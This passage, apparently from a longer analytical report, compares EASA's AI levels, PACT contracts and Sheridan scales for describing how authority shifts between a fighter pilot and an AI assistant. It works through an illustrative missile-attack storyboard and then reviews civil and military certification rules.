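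An AI system is hard to place among these levels if its pilot is on board but has no time to react. Level 2 requires a user who can intervene in every decision or action, which this pilot can't do in practice. Level 3B has no user, and level 3A relies on alerts coming early enough to be useful. The closest fit is probably 3A, but a developer could point to the cancel button and argue for 2A.

### How a developer works out the level

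The developer first lists everyone who will interact with the system and records their roles, responsibilities and likely training. The developer also records whether each person will cooperate with the system, collaborate with it or do neither.

The next step is to identify each user's goals and the high-level tasks that serve them. A high-level task is a cluster of tasks at the highest level at which the person and the system interact. In EASA's example, the goal is to manage the flight profile, and one high-level task is to descend. The AI system controls speed with the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim and does not use the throttle.

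The developer then decides where the system begins and ends, and writes a concept of operations, a description of how people will use the system in practice. It includes:

- scenarios for the high-level tasks, including some in which the AI performs badly;
- the division of tasks between the users and the system;
- the operational domain, meaning the conditions, such as weather and geography, in which the system should work;
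- the risks and limitations that the developer already knows about.

A functional analysis also breaks the system's work into its smallest parts and identifies which of them contain a machine-learning model. EASA also expects user representatives to take part in planning, design and testing. The developer reads the level off the table and justifies it only after these steps.

Suppose a company follows these steps for machine-learning software that re-routes a fighter. The user is the pilot, the goal is to get home, and the high-level task is re-routing. According to the concept of operations, the software normally suggests routes and leaves the flying to the pilot. When fuel is critically low, it turns onto the best route by itself, and the pilot can check the decision and cancel the turn. Suggesting routes is level 1B and turning is level 2A, so the software is level 2A. It keeps that level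 even on flights where fuel never runs that low and it only suggests routes.

### The rules behind a single, fixed level

Issue 02 gives a level only to systems that contain a machine-learning model. A chaff dispenser that fires by fixed rules has no level, even if it fires without input from the pilot, while a machine-learning model that only recommends chaff is at Level 1B. The levels therefore cannot rank all the software on an aircraft by authority.

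EASA also warns developers against splitting a system into small functions when they classify it. For example, software that guides a landing by camera may discard blurred images many times a second without anyone checking. On its own, that function would look like level 3B because it makes unsupervised decisions, although the software as a whole only advises the pilot. Developers avoid this misclassification by classifying high-level tasks instead.

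The rule is harder to apply to a combat assistant. Software that ranks radar signals may also discard most of them before the pilot sees them, and one of those could come from a missile. Whether this is a minor internal step or a decision the pilot should oversee depends on how the developer describes the high-level task. "Defend the aircraft" is broad enough to include a good deal of automatic filtering, unlike the narrower "identify threats".

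When several levels apply to a system, because it has several parts or tasks, the highest becomes the level of the whole. Let ℓᵢ(*t*) be the level that high-level task *i* would have at time *t* if the developer classified it alone. The level of the system is then

*L* = max ℓᵢ(*t*)

over all its tasks and every moment of its operation. The formula is not EASA's, but it shows what the rule leaves out. A PACT description keeps a value for each task at each moment, and the EASA level keeps only the largest. A system with eleven tasks at 1A and one that reaches 2B for ten seconds is at level 2B. So is a system that works at 2B on all twelve from take-off to landing.

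EASA notes that the levels in an automation scheme can change during an operation, for instance between phases of flight or when equipment degrades, while the AI level is static and reflects the system's highest capability. The AI level is static largely because it is an input to development. A developer cannot collect better training data at the moment the software takes over a task, so evidence for the highest level has to exist before the flight, however rarely the system reaches it.

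However, the rule could discourage developers from adding an automatic emergency mode that would save lives. Adding one such mode raises the level of the whole system, so they may have to meet more objectives for parts that only advise.

It could also encourage developers to divide their products. The aviation standard that EASA cites describes an airborne system as related items arranged to perform a specific function or functions. Under that definition, chaff release and re-routing could be two systems with two levels, or one assistant with the higher of the two. EASA's rules allow tasks to have different levels only if they belong to separate systems. Separating them is reasonable if they are independent. If they share a threat model, an error in it could affect both, and separate levels would hide that connection.

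### Moving tasks without moving the level

The division of work between the user and the AI system can change while the system's level stays fixed. EASA defines the allocation scheme as the whole set of tasks that either of them may hold, and the allocation pattern as the set that the AI system holds at a given moment.

Its example is a system that manages altitude. The scheme might include moving the horizontal control surfaces, extending or retracting the flaps, setting a reference altitude and engaging the autopilot, and setting thrust. The system has access only to things that affect altitude. In the cruise, its pattern may only involve monitoring and managing speed to hold the altitude. During the initial climb, the pattern may include flaps, ailerons, thrust, attitude and speed. Both patterns fit within the same scheme, and the AI level does not change.

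The scheme is fixed at both levels 2A and 2B. At 2A the patterns are predefined, so the developer could specify one for the climb and another for the cruise, and an assessor could examine each. At 2B the pattern is dynamic, and the user and the system can rearrange tasks between them in real time.

The pattern at time *t*, *P*(*t*), is always a subset of the scheme, *S*. Four tasks allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Twelve tasks allow 4,096, the same as the number of combinations for twelve PACT contracts with two permitted levels each. A 2A system might use only three or four of the possible patterns. A 2B system could in principle use any of them unless the developer rules some out.

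The patterns contain less information than a set of PACT levels, though. Under EASA's principle, either the user or the AI system has a task, but never both at once. A pattern can therefore show that the software has the task of turning onto a new route, but not whether it must ask first, wait for an objection or simply turn. Splitting the job into "prepare the turn" and "approve the turn" would help, but EASA wants every task to be discrete and complete, and these two parts are arguably neither.

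Issue 02 is also vague about who may change the pattern. At 2A the system follows the plan. For collaboration, one objective is that the system should be able to modify the pattern, accept a modification, or both, which allows adaptive and adaptable automation. EASA does not state whether the pilot's or the system's choice prevails if they conflict over a change. Level 2 requires that the user can override the system at any time, so the pilot presumably decides, as long as he or she is able to override it.

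PACT is more specific here because each contract lists the conditions that move a task between pilot and software. EASA requires no such list for a 2B system. A developer could include one in the concept of operations, which would be wise for a combat assistant because an assessor can't tell from the word "dynamic" alone what might cause the software to take over the flaps.

Some of EASA's other objectives resemble the British Cognitive Cockpit. A system should be able to handle a user's rejection of its proposal. It should also be able to detect poor decisions by the user when time is short, but it then only alerts and assists the user, whereas a PACT contract could let the software increase its own authority when the pilot seemed overloaded.

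Authority can also shift at level 3A. EASA allows a user who normally acts only as a safeguard to return to partial or even full authority, depending on events, while the system stays at 3A. The concept paper states explicitly in its passage on classification that the level does not change in operation, so its mention elsewhere of the "migration" of a system between levels 2A, 2B and 3A most likely refers to a redesign over the years.

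### What the level is for

The EASA objectives a developer must meet depend on the system's AI level and its criticality, which EASA expresses as an assurance level. Some objectives apply to all four AI levels from 1A to 2B. Others start at 1B or 2A, and a final group applies only to 2B. The assurance level then determines whether the developer must meet an objective with independent checking, must meet it without such checking, or may choose whether to meet it. EASA treats AI level and criticality as largely independent, so even a level 1A system can be highly critical.

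Every developer must carry out the full trustworthiness analysis, even for a simple system. This analysis includes the classification itself and assessments of safety, security and ethics. If a developer cannot fully explain a model or prove that it learned correctly, EASA may also expect an extra layer of protection, such as a monitor that disables the AI and switches to a conventional backup. EASA thinks a system is more likely to need this protection when its AI level is higher and its function is more critical.

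For now, criticality restricts what a developer can build far more than the AI level does. EASA has little operational experience with machine learning, and for some of the hardest objectives it has no accepted way to show compliance. Under Issue 02 it will therefore accept supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, only where no item in the AI part of the system needs assurance level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. These limits are the same at all four AI levels, so of the 16 combinations of AI level and assurance level (A to D), eight allow supervised learning and four allow unsupervised learning.

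Developers cannot easily design around this limit. In conventional designs, they can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for one item because an independent item backs it up. EASA does not allow that reduction for items inside the AI part. It also requires the model to be frozen at approval, which rules out learning in service.

An agent like Centaur would fall outside Issue 02 even if it were reclassified from 2B to 2A, for two reasons. It learned by reinforcement learning, which Issue 02 does not cover. And if a bad manoeuvre could destroy the aircraft, the software commanding the manoeuvre would ordinarily need software level A or B, whatever its AI level, and Issue 02 does not cover those levels either.

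### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA took the first step from guidance to rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice covers levels 1 and 2.

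In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that its proposal would still classify systems by their level of authority and use safety impact as an additional criterion. It would also limit criticality at first and continue to forbid learning during operation. Developers could update a model, but they would have to train it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled process. If a combat programme followed the same rule, it could retrain a threat classifier between flights, as Lockheed Martin did in the Overwatch test, but every new version would have to go through that process.

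The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the only decision-makers, Halldale reports, and warns against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Taken literally, this position would exclude level 2B and the landing decision that EASA places at 2A. Airliners already carry automation that acts without pilot confirmation, such as the autopilot that flies a TCAS order, so the objection needs a reason specific to AI. The association's reason is that systems are unsuitable if nobody can trace how they reached a decision. This is a strong argument against approving today's neural networks for such tasks, but a weaker one against having a level for them, since a regulator needs some way to classify a system before refusing it.

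Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050. These dates are not directly comparable with the Gripen flights, in which software was already choosing and flying manoeuvres, because a test flight with a safety pilot is much easier to authorise than an airliner with passengers.

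The proposed rules were still not final in September 2026. Ryan reported that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, and calls it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge instead of learning from examples. It would therefore remove one of Centaur's two obstacles, at least in principle.

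The ladder also gains a level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or a link to a decision. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, reports that contact with the user is the only difference between levels 0 and 1. Project Overwatch shows its labels to the pilot, so it would be at level 1. The distinction is clear but can be deceptive, because a model that cleaned up the radar data before Overwatch received it might look like level 0, yet an error there could mislead the pilot as badly as one in Overwatch. Whether such a model belongs at level 0 depends largely on how strictly EASA interprets "without link to decision-making".

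According to the essay, Proposed Issue 03 also describes two forms of oversight for level 3. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent system replaces the human supervisor. Delegated oversight is ambitious because the supervising system has to recognise errors that the supervised one has missed, perhaps in conditions that confuse both.

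The same essay reports that EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes flying safer overall, which could matter for systems like automatic ground-collision avoidance. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures, could not take the level below a set minimum and would need approval from a special EASA board. Issue 02 allows no such reduction.

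EASA's summaries of the 2025 and 2026 proposals do not mention whether an AI level stays fixed in operation. Nothing in them suggests that EASA has abandoned the rule that it does, and the proposals still link assurance to authority, which would be hard to do if the level could change. Even so, a developer should check the full texts before relying on the wording of Issue 02.

### Two sets of answers to the five questions

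The five questions have different answers for the AI level and for the allocation pattern, so a description of an assistant needs both.

| Question | AI level | Allocation pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To what does it attach? | A whole AI system | The tasks in the allocation scheme |
| Can it change in flight? | No | Yes, between predefined patterns at 2A and dynamically at 2B |
| Who or what may change it? | The developer, through a redesign | The predefined plan at 2A; the user or the system at 2B |
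| What limits the change? | A redesign needs a new classification | The fixed allocation scheme |
| What evidence follows from it? | A set of objectives, adjusted for criticality | Documentation in the concept of operations, but no separate set of objectives |

EASA's scheme is clearly better than the other two at specifying what evidence a developer needs. Unlike a Sheridan number or a PACT level, an EASA level comes with a list of things to demonstrate, so a developer can find out years before the first flight what the regulator will ask for.

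The scheme is much weaker at telling two assistants apart. One 2B assistant might be able to take over only re-routing and the radio, while another could also take the flight controls whenever it and the pilot agreed. Both have the same level, and if they also had the same criticality, the same objectives would apply. An assessor would have to compare their allocation schemes to see that only one could ever fly the aircraft.

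## One missile attack described on all three scales

The annex to Taylor and colleagues' paper contains a storyboard that an assessor can use to compare the schemes task by task. It gives clock times, cockpit messages and PACT levels for a flight. In about 90 seconds, a low-flying pilot meets two missile threats, loses fuel and shows signs of overload. Several PACT levels then change in quick succession, some up and some down.

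### The attack and the fuel leak

The imaginary FireFox jet is flying home alone at 450 knots, between 100 and 300 feet above the ground, about five minutes after bombing an airfield. The pilot is flying by hand. Taylor and colleagues named the assistant ODIN.

| Time | What happens | Tasks and their PACT levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16:06:30 | The aircraft detects the radar of a missile site | Jamming 3; turn side-on to the radar 2; chaff 5, then 4; decoy launch 3; end of jamming 5 |
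| 16:06:39 | The chaff dispenser fails and a missile approaches | Flares 5; automatic evasion 5 |
| 16:06:46 | A missile radar locks on, and a launch follows | Jamming 4; turn to break the lock 2 |
| 16:07:10 | The radar stops, but the aircraft is leaking fuel | System check 5 |
| 16:07:30 | The pilot needs a route to safe airspace | Re-routing 2 |
| Later, no time given | ODIN finds signs of overload and a loss of height | Flight-control advice 1 → 2; ground avoidance 2 → 3; jamming 3 → 4; flares 3 → 4; evasive manoeuvre 3 → 2 |

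ODIN responds to the radar at four levels within nine seconds. It offers to jam the radar, and the offer lapses if the pilot does nothing. It suggests a right turn but leaves the flying to the pilot. It then releases a burst of chaff without asking. Less than 30% of the chaff now remains, so under the contract the level drops to 4 and ODIN announces the next burst before releasing it. If the pilot does nothing this time, the chaff goes out, so inaction now has the opposite effect from the one it had on the jamming offer a few seconds earlier.

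The dispenser then fails, and the pilot looks down to restart its power while a missile approaches from the left. ODIN releases flares and repeats a spoken warning until the pilot acknowledges it. It also starts an automatic evasive turn, which the pilot interrupts five seconds before impact with a last-ditch manoeuvre. The aircraft's infrared countermeasures set the missile off 200 metres away. Another missile bursts much closer and shakes the airframe. Fuel is soon critically low, and a pressurisation failure limits the aircraft to 20,000 feet. ODIN displays two routes and recommends one, which the pilot accepts.

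Squadron Leader O'Dell flew these events in the project's demonstration, at least as far as the pilot's question about the pressurisation failure. He presumably used a simulated cockpit, since the jet was imaginary. Taylor and colleagues added the disorientation segment for their paper and worked through it only in writing. They attached it to a closing episode in which the pilot's capacity was reduced, so the demonstration may already have included the changes to jamming, flares and evasive manoeuvres, but the timelines they identify as flown do not show those changes.

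The table also has gaps that a real contract would need to fill. Flares are at level 5 when the missile approaches but at level 3 in the plan for the flight home. Jamming goes from level 3 to 4 and later returns to 3 with no explanation. Perhaps each entry is a separate task, so that releasing flares at an approaching missile has a different contract from releasing them as a precaution. Automatic evasion, the turn to break a radar lock and the later evasive manoeuvre would then be separate tasks too, and an engineer who grouped them could not give the group a single level.

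### Four levels rise and one falls

While the pilot studies the route display instead of climbing, the aircraft is only 250 feet, or 76 metres, above the ground. At 450 knots, or about 232 metres per second, a two-degree descent would lose roughly 8 metres of height every second, and the aircraft would hit flat ground in a little over nine seconds.

ODIN first raises the levels for flight-control advice and ground avoidance, and prompts the pilot to check the altitude and then the flight plan. The pilot accepts the advice, starts the climb, turns onto the new heading and deploys a towed radar decoy. The defensive levels change only afterwards. The levels for jamming and flares rise, partly because the new route passes within range of another missile system, and the level for the evasive manoeuvre falls because fuel is short.

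No single number can describe this change. The average of the five levels rises from 2.4 to 3 and the highest rises from 3 to 4, but neither figure shows that ODIN may no longer fly an evasive manoeuvre.

### The same changes on the other scales

No regulator or research group appears to have published a conversion between these schemes. The table below is therefore based on a comparison of their definitions, and another engineer could justify slightly different entries. The ten-level column follows the 2000 list. The last column classifies each task as if it were a separate system that used machine learning. The part of ODIN that recommended actions used stored expert knowledge rather than machine learning, so it would have no level under Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper.

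| Task | PACT | Ten levels | Four functions | EASA level, task alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight-control advice | 1 → 2 | 4, no change | Analysis may rise; deciding stays at 4 | 1B, no change |
| Ground avoidance | 2 → 3 | 4 → 5 | Deciding 4 → 5; acting low → high | 1B → 2A |
| Jamming | 3 → 4 | 5 → 6 | Deciding 5 → 6; acting stays high | 2A, no change |
| Flares | 3 → 4 | 5 → 6 | Deciding 5 → 6; acting stays high | 2A, no change |
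| Evasive manoeuvre | 3 → 2 | 5 → 4 | Deciding 5 → 4; acting high → low | 2A → 1B |

The ten-level list shows four of the five changes, all in the right direction. It also preserves the most important boundary for jamming and flares, the point where the pilot's silence becomes permission. The 1978 wording works less well. Its level 6 required "plenty of time" for a veto, which ODIN hardly leaves when it fits everything from the radar warning to the second burst of chaff into nine seconds.

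The ten Sheridan levels divide advice more finely than PACT does. The 2000 list gives separate levels to a full set of options, a shortlist and a single recommendation, all of which fall under PACT's Advisory level. The difference could matter for re-routing, because ODIN narrows the possible routes home to two before the pilot sees any. An assessor told only "PACT level 2" would not know how far ODIN had narrowed the options.

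PACT and Sheridan's ten-level scale match poorly at the automatic end. PACT level 5 corresponds roughly to Sheridan's levels 7 to 9, but none of those levels includes the pilot's power to interrupt, which the pilot uses against ODIN's evasive turn.

The four-function model makes it easier to see what kind of authority has moved. ODIN releases the flares both before and after the change, and the only difference is that it no longer needs the pilot's consent. In the evasive manoeuvre, the pilot takes back both the flying and the workload. The change in flight-control advice may also show up in the model, because ODIN now has to decide on its own when the pilot needs an altitude warning. Assessors could disagree about whether that counts as more automated analysis.

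EASA's categories show only two of the five changes, and they miss those in jamming and flares. A reader who knows only that flares are at 2A cannot tell whether ODIN asks before releasing them or releases them unless stopped. The official classification would show even less, because its level is static and ODIN as a whole would have the same level when the radar appears, when the missile bursts and when the pilot becomes overloaded.

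### Advice that waits for a question

At PACT level 1, At Call, the software advises only when the pilot asks, while at PACT level 2 it advises without a request. Levels 2 to 4 of the 2000 list differ in how many options the computer offers, so advice gets the same number on that list whether or not the pilot asked for it.

Johnson and colleagues found that only the human can request options in the original table of the 1978 scale. On a strict reading, the scale therefore covers only advice given on request. PACT's At Call level fits it well, but PACT's Advisory level, where the software offers advice without being asked, has no equivalent.

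A scale of authority can reasonably omit this distinction, since the pilot makes every decision in either case. But the change from level 1 to level 2 may matter more than any other in the storyboard, because the recovery begins with advice the pilot did not request. A pilot who does not know that the aircraft is descending has no reason to ask about altitude, so at level 1 the advice would never come.

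A real pilot might not respond as well as the one in the scenario. Taylor and colleagues wrote the pilot's replies as well as ODIN's warnings, and a pilot absorbed in a route display might acknowledge "Check altitude" without looking up. The scenario is not evidence that the warning works, but it shows why a description of the assistant should include who starts each exchange. An engineer using the ten-level list or EASA's levels could add this in a note.

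### Rules agreed before take-off

EASA separates level 2A from 2B partly by the allocation pattern, which is predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B. A PACT contract has features of both.

The case for 2A is that the contract already lists every level ODIN may use and what triggers each change. During the attack, ODIN follows rules the pilot has accepted rather than negotiating a new division of work. This resembles EASA's account of cooperation, in which the system helps users accomplish their own goals and shared situation awareness is unnecessary. Predefined patterns can also vary during a flight.

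The case for 2B is that nobody can know before take-off whether or when flares will move to level 4, because that depends on ODIN's estimate of the pilot's capacity. EASA treats the ability to readjust tasks in real time as a sign of collaboration, and ODIN does something close to that. It also answers the pilot's spoken questions about routes and changes of level, although it never discusses whether a change is a good idea.

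"Predefined" can also mean either settled before approval or settled before the mission. A developer describes the allocation of tasks in the concept of operations, which EASA uses to assess the system. A PACT pilot may agree a contract while planning that day's mission, perhaps years after approval. The arrangement is then predefined for the pilot even though the assessor has never seen it.

A fixed set of contracts with triggers such as the chaff count would fit 2A fairly well, because an assessor could examine every arrangement and the measurements that lead to it. The rule for flares fits less well, because it relies on an uncertain inference about a person. A developer in doubt should choose the higher level, so 2B is the safer classification for ODIN. But EASA wrote its 2B guidance for partners that share an understanding of the situation and solve problems together, and much of it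 has little to do with releasing flares under an agreed rule.

Recording the allocation pattern would not recover the missing changes either. Releasing flares is ODIN's task at both PACT levels 3 and 4, so the pattern stays the same when ODIN no longer needs consent. The pattern would show ground avoidance moving to ODIN and the evasive manoeuvre moving to the pilot, but the task-by-task EASA levels already show both changes.

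### A pilot who cannot intervene

Taylor and colleagues sketched a worse version of the disorientation, in which the pilot knows something is wrong but cannot correct it. The aircraft climbs away from the ground but banks 25 degrees to the left, then 45, then 95. ODIN raises flight control in steps from level 1 to level 3 and tells the pilot to roll right and pull up. The bank reaches 145 degrees, almost upside down, with the nose 18 degrees below the horizon and the ground 1,000 feet away. Flight control then rises to level 4, and ODIN announces an automatic recovery and levels the wings. In a milder version, the pilot recovers the aircraft at 3,000 feet and flight control never goes above level 3.

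The timelines for both versions also show electronic countermeasures falling from level 3 to level 2, although the paper's table of countermeasures puts the defensive aids at level 4. This is probably a misprint. A contract that repeated it would require a badly disoriented pilot to do the jamming by hand.

PACT level 4 correctly describes the pilot's authority to revoke the recovery, but not the pilot's ability to do so.

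This problem is more awkward for EASA, because level 2 requires a user who can intervene, and a recovery system for incapacitated pilots is designed for when the pilot cannot. Level 3A is probably the closest fit, as it is when a pilot has no time to react, but it relies on an alert that an unconscious pilot cannot respond to.

Classifying the recovery as 3A would put ODIN's route advice at 3A too, even though the recovery would last only a few seconds. Issue 02 has no objectives for level 3, so the developer would have to turn to the proposed Issue 03. The developer could instead make the recovery a separate system that works by fixed rules, outside the AI classification. That system would still take control from someone who may be unable to object, and an assessor would have to judge whether that was acceptable without an AI level as a guide.

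The ten-level list has a similar weakness at level 6, where the computer allows time for a veto that the pilot may be unable to use. Level 7 describes the recovery better, although the pilot may be unable to hear the report that follows. PACT has the advantage of recording the trigger in its contract, so an assessor can see that ODIN takes more authority when it judges that the pilot has lost capacity, and can ask how often that judgement is wrong.

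### Two assistants at level 2A

Suppose two companies offer assistants that use machine learning to release flares and steer away from the ground. Both assistants have the same allocation scheme and predefined pattern. The consent assistant always asks the pilot before acting, which is PACT level 3. The veto assistant always announces an action and carries it out unless the pilot cancels it, which is PACT level 4. Both fit EASA's broad level 2A.

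A pilot who answers every prompt correctly and in time would get the same result from either. Now suppose the pilot is busy and answers only 60% of the prompts in time, though always correctly. In ten real attacks and ten false alarms, the average results for flares would be:

| Assistant | Releases in ten real attacks | Releases in ten false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | 6 | 0 |
| Veto | 10 | 4 |

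The consent assistant leaves the aircraft without flares in four real attacks, while the veto assistant wastes flares on four false alarms. If the pilot answers a share *p* of the prompts, the consent assistant responds to a share *p* of the real attacks and the veto assistant wastes flares on 1 − *p* of the false alarms. If the pilot answers none, the consent assistant never releases flares and the veto assistant always does. The pilot in the storyboard ignores the advice to drop the external tanks and is slow to act on the new route. The difference matters more for ground avoidance, where one unanswered request could destroy the aircraft.

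The two assistants' ratings differ in one digit on both PACT and the 2000 list. Comparing allocation schemes would not reveal the difference, because the tasks are identical. An assessor working under EASA's guidance could still find it in the concept of operations, which must describe how users interact with the system. How easy this was would depend on how carefully the developer had written that description.

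### What each scheme can express

Authority that differs between tasks and authority that shifts in flight should be judged separately, because a scheme can handle one and fail at the other. In 2011 Sheridan tried to sharpen a related set of distinctions, between level of automation, adaptive automation and allocation authority (the right to decide who does what). ODIN's flares show why these should be kept separate. After the change, the level on the 2000 list is 6, but that number covers only the level of automation. The automation is also adaptive, because the software made the change, and allocation authority began with the pilot, who agreed the rule before take-off.

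| Scheme | Authority that differs between tasks | Authority that shifts in flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten levels | Yes, with one number for each task | Only as separate snapshots |
| Four functions | Yes, with one profile for each task | The model allows it but has no standard way to write the rule |
| PACT | Yes | Yes, with the trigger and the permitted levels |
| EASA AI level | No | No |
| EASA allocation pattern | Partly: who has a task, but not whether consent is necessary | Partly: only when a task changes hands |

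Both Sheridan scales pass the test for individual tasks if the engineer states which list is being used and rates each task separately instead of giving the whole assistant one number. When authority shifts, the scales can describe the level *L*(*t*) at any moment but not the set of rules *R* that changes it. A log showing flares at level 5 and then at level 6 would be accurate, and an investigator could use it after an accident. But the pilot would not learn from it before take-off that a high workload estimate could cause the change.

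PACT passes both tests, though not completely. Of the three schemes, it shows most clearly whose consent each task needs, and it is the only one that records why a level changes. However, it depends on a precise list of tasks, and its rules are easy to leave out. Even PACT's developers did not explain the returns to level 3 in the storyboard.

The EASA level fails both tests because it is designed to classify a whole system once. The allocation pattern describes a flight better, and a developer could make it much more informative by recording the form of consent beside each task. The record would then distinguish "Flares: AI system, acts unless stopped" from "Flares: AI system, asks first", and would show the change that EASA's categories miss in the missile attack.

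## What each scheme gives a military certifier

EASA does not certify fighters, and military airworthiness rules classify fighter software mainly by how much harm a failure could do. A military certifier that also wants to describe how a combat assistant's authority changes in flight has to borrow a scheme or write one.

### Where EU aviation law stops

The EU's basic aviation law is Regulation 2018/1139, and EASA's *Article 1* (2018) reprints its opening articles. Article 2 excludes aircraft of any type, and their engines, parts and equipment, while they carry out military activities under a member state's control. It also excludes police, customs and search-and-rescue flights. Member states must still ensure that all these flights have "due regard" to the law's safety objectives and, where appropriate, keep safely apart from other aircraft. The United Kingdom kept the exclusion after leaving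 the EU, and its version makes the Secretary of State responsible for due regard in military aviation.

A member state can choose to apply parts of the law, including the section on airworthiness, to some or all of its military flying. It must give the Commission and EASA its reasons, and the Commission can reject the decision if it finds that the rules would not work there. This could suit a military transport that shares its design with an airliner. It would be less useful for a combat assistant, because the AI levels come from a concept paper that EASA describes as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. The terms of reference for the rules that will follow the paper, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list civil regulations for amendment.

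The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap because, as the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) points out, it excludes systems that serve exclusively military purposes. For a combat assistant, EASA's levels are therefore at most a reference taken from civil aviation.

### Levels in military rules

The US armed services draw an aircraft's certification basis, the set of criteria it has to meet, from the handbook MIL-HDBK-516. *MIL-HDBK-516 Revision C* (2014) covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It is for guidance only, so its criteria become requirements only when a certification authority adopts them for a particular aircraft.

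The US Air Force advisory *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) explains how the handbook applies to AI. Traditional flight software is predictable because it has a finite set of programmed states. Learned software has no such set, and the usual tests may not be enough to verify it. AI that supports a safety-critical function therefore typically falls short of some of the handbook's expectations for software. The programme office may have to build a special architecture around the AI and tailor the criteria. The Air Force wants the office to consult the airworthiness specialists early.

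The advisory applies to any safety-critical function and contains no scale of autonomy. Software that recommends flares and software that releases them would get the same treatment if both supported a safety-critical function. This is sensible because bad advice can also destroy an aircraft, but the programme office still has to work out what difference the pilot's consent makes.

A new edition, MIL-HDBK-516D, came out on 29 May 2026. *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026), a notice from the consultancy Dayton Aerospace, describes its new layout. Each entry pairs a standard with a method of compliance. The method separates the checks a developer must finish before flight testing from those that can wait until operations or operational testing, and divides them into examination, analysis, demonstration and test. For an assistant, a certifier could require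 analysis of every rule for changing levels before the first flight and leave some trials of pilots' awareness until later. In *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025), Dayton Aerospace had expected the new edition to replace most criteria about a developer's process with measurable outcomes.

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition*, an older document, also uses levels. It includes a figure that sets an uncrewed system's levels of awareness against its levels of control.

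European military authorities have a comparable handbook, the European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria. The Italian Ministry of Defence (2025) attaches it to its own certification rule, together with annexes on subjects such as in-flight refuelling, cyber security and the load on a pilot's neck during ejection. A certifier can write an annex for a hazard that the general criteria miss, and could write one for authority that shifts between pilot and software.

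The European Defence Agency, which helps EU states cooperate on defence, has no power to impose such an annex. Its white paper is largely the work of volunteers from industry, universities and defence ministries, and does not bind member states. The paper anticipates higher levels of autonomy in military systems. One hazard it lists is directly relevant to a combat assistant: an AI system acts outside the decision-making autonomy that people assigned to it, and starts an engagement or an escalation that nobody can control any longer. An assessor can check for this only if someone has written down the assigned limits.

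The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, goes further by requiring a project to assess the effects on people, and analyse how functions divide between humans and AI, in every mode and at every level of autonomy the system has. The analysis must show that humans remain accountable and in control, and it feeds into the safety case and legal review. An assistant that may release flares at PACT level 3 or 4 would therefore need an analysis for both levels, whereas EASA's method classifies a system only by its highest level.

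JSP 936 refers to the Autonomy Spectrum Framework, a diagram in the UK's Defence AI Strategy, for a description of the levels, which run from manual operation through automation to autonomy. The framework does not set how much evidence a developer needs. JSP 936 applies at every level, and tells projects to consider that higher levels usually leave less room for human decisions. A project's ethical risk determines how senior the official who approves it must be. If the risk is critical, approval must come from one of the ministry's two most senior civil servants or a minister, and AI in weapons always merits special attention.

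JSP 936 is a policy on AI and does not replace the airworthiness rules of the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying. The second part of JSP 936 contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research tool developed with the ministry's science laboratory, describes this part as unavailable to the public, so a supplier has to ask the ministry for it.

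### Six things a certifier needs to know

None of these documents sets out everything a certifier would need to know about an assistant whose authority shifts. A working list would include:

1. The levels allowed for each task. This covers levels that follow a fault as well as those the designer prefers. If the display fails and the pilot can no longer see a request for approval, a dispenser at PACT level 3 will never release anything. The designer has to choose between leaving it there and moving it to level 4.

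2. The hazard at each level. Flares at level 3 may fail to go out because the pilot missed the request. At level 4 they may go out beside a refuelling tanker because the pilot missed the announcement. The first hazard calls for a better alert and the second for a block on releases near friendly aircraft, so a single hazard entry for "flares" would be too coarse.

3. Every permitted change. The certifier needs the starting level, the new level, the trigger and who or what applies the rule. The list also has to cover the way back, and what happens when two rules conflict.

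4. Whether the pilot knows the current level. Drawings of the display cannot settle this, since experiments have found that operators often miss changes of mode. It takes trials with pilots who are busy with something else.

5. Whether the pilot can take the task back in time. A cancel button shows only that the designer intended it.

6. How far anyone can trust the learned parts. The answer has to state the conditions in which the evidence holds, and how the pilot or the system would know that those conditions no longer apply.

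The fourth and fifth items involve far more than a level can record. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, uses EASA's categories to describe how much an AI system may do, then adds 165 detailed requirements in eight areas. Design teams have applied these requirements to three prototypes. One helps a lone pilot recover from being startled, which typically disrupts thinking for about 20 seconds. A missile eight seconds away would arrive before such a pilot had recovered, even if the cancel button worked perfectly.

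Loss of practice can have the same effect. The European Defence Agency gives the example of an AI system that flies a difficult phase of flight until wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, makes it switch off. The pilot then has to take over in the worst conditions, after some time without flying that phase by hand. JSP 936 therefore requires training to include unusual cases that force a team to use its fallback methods.

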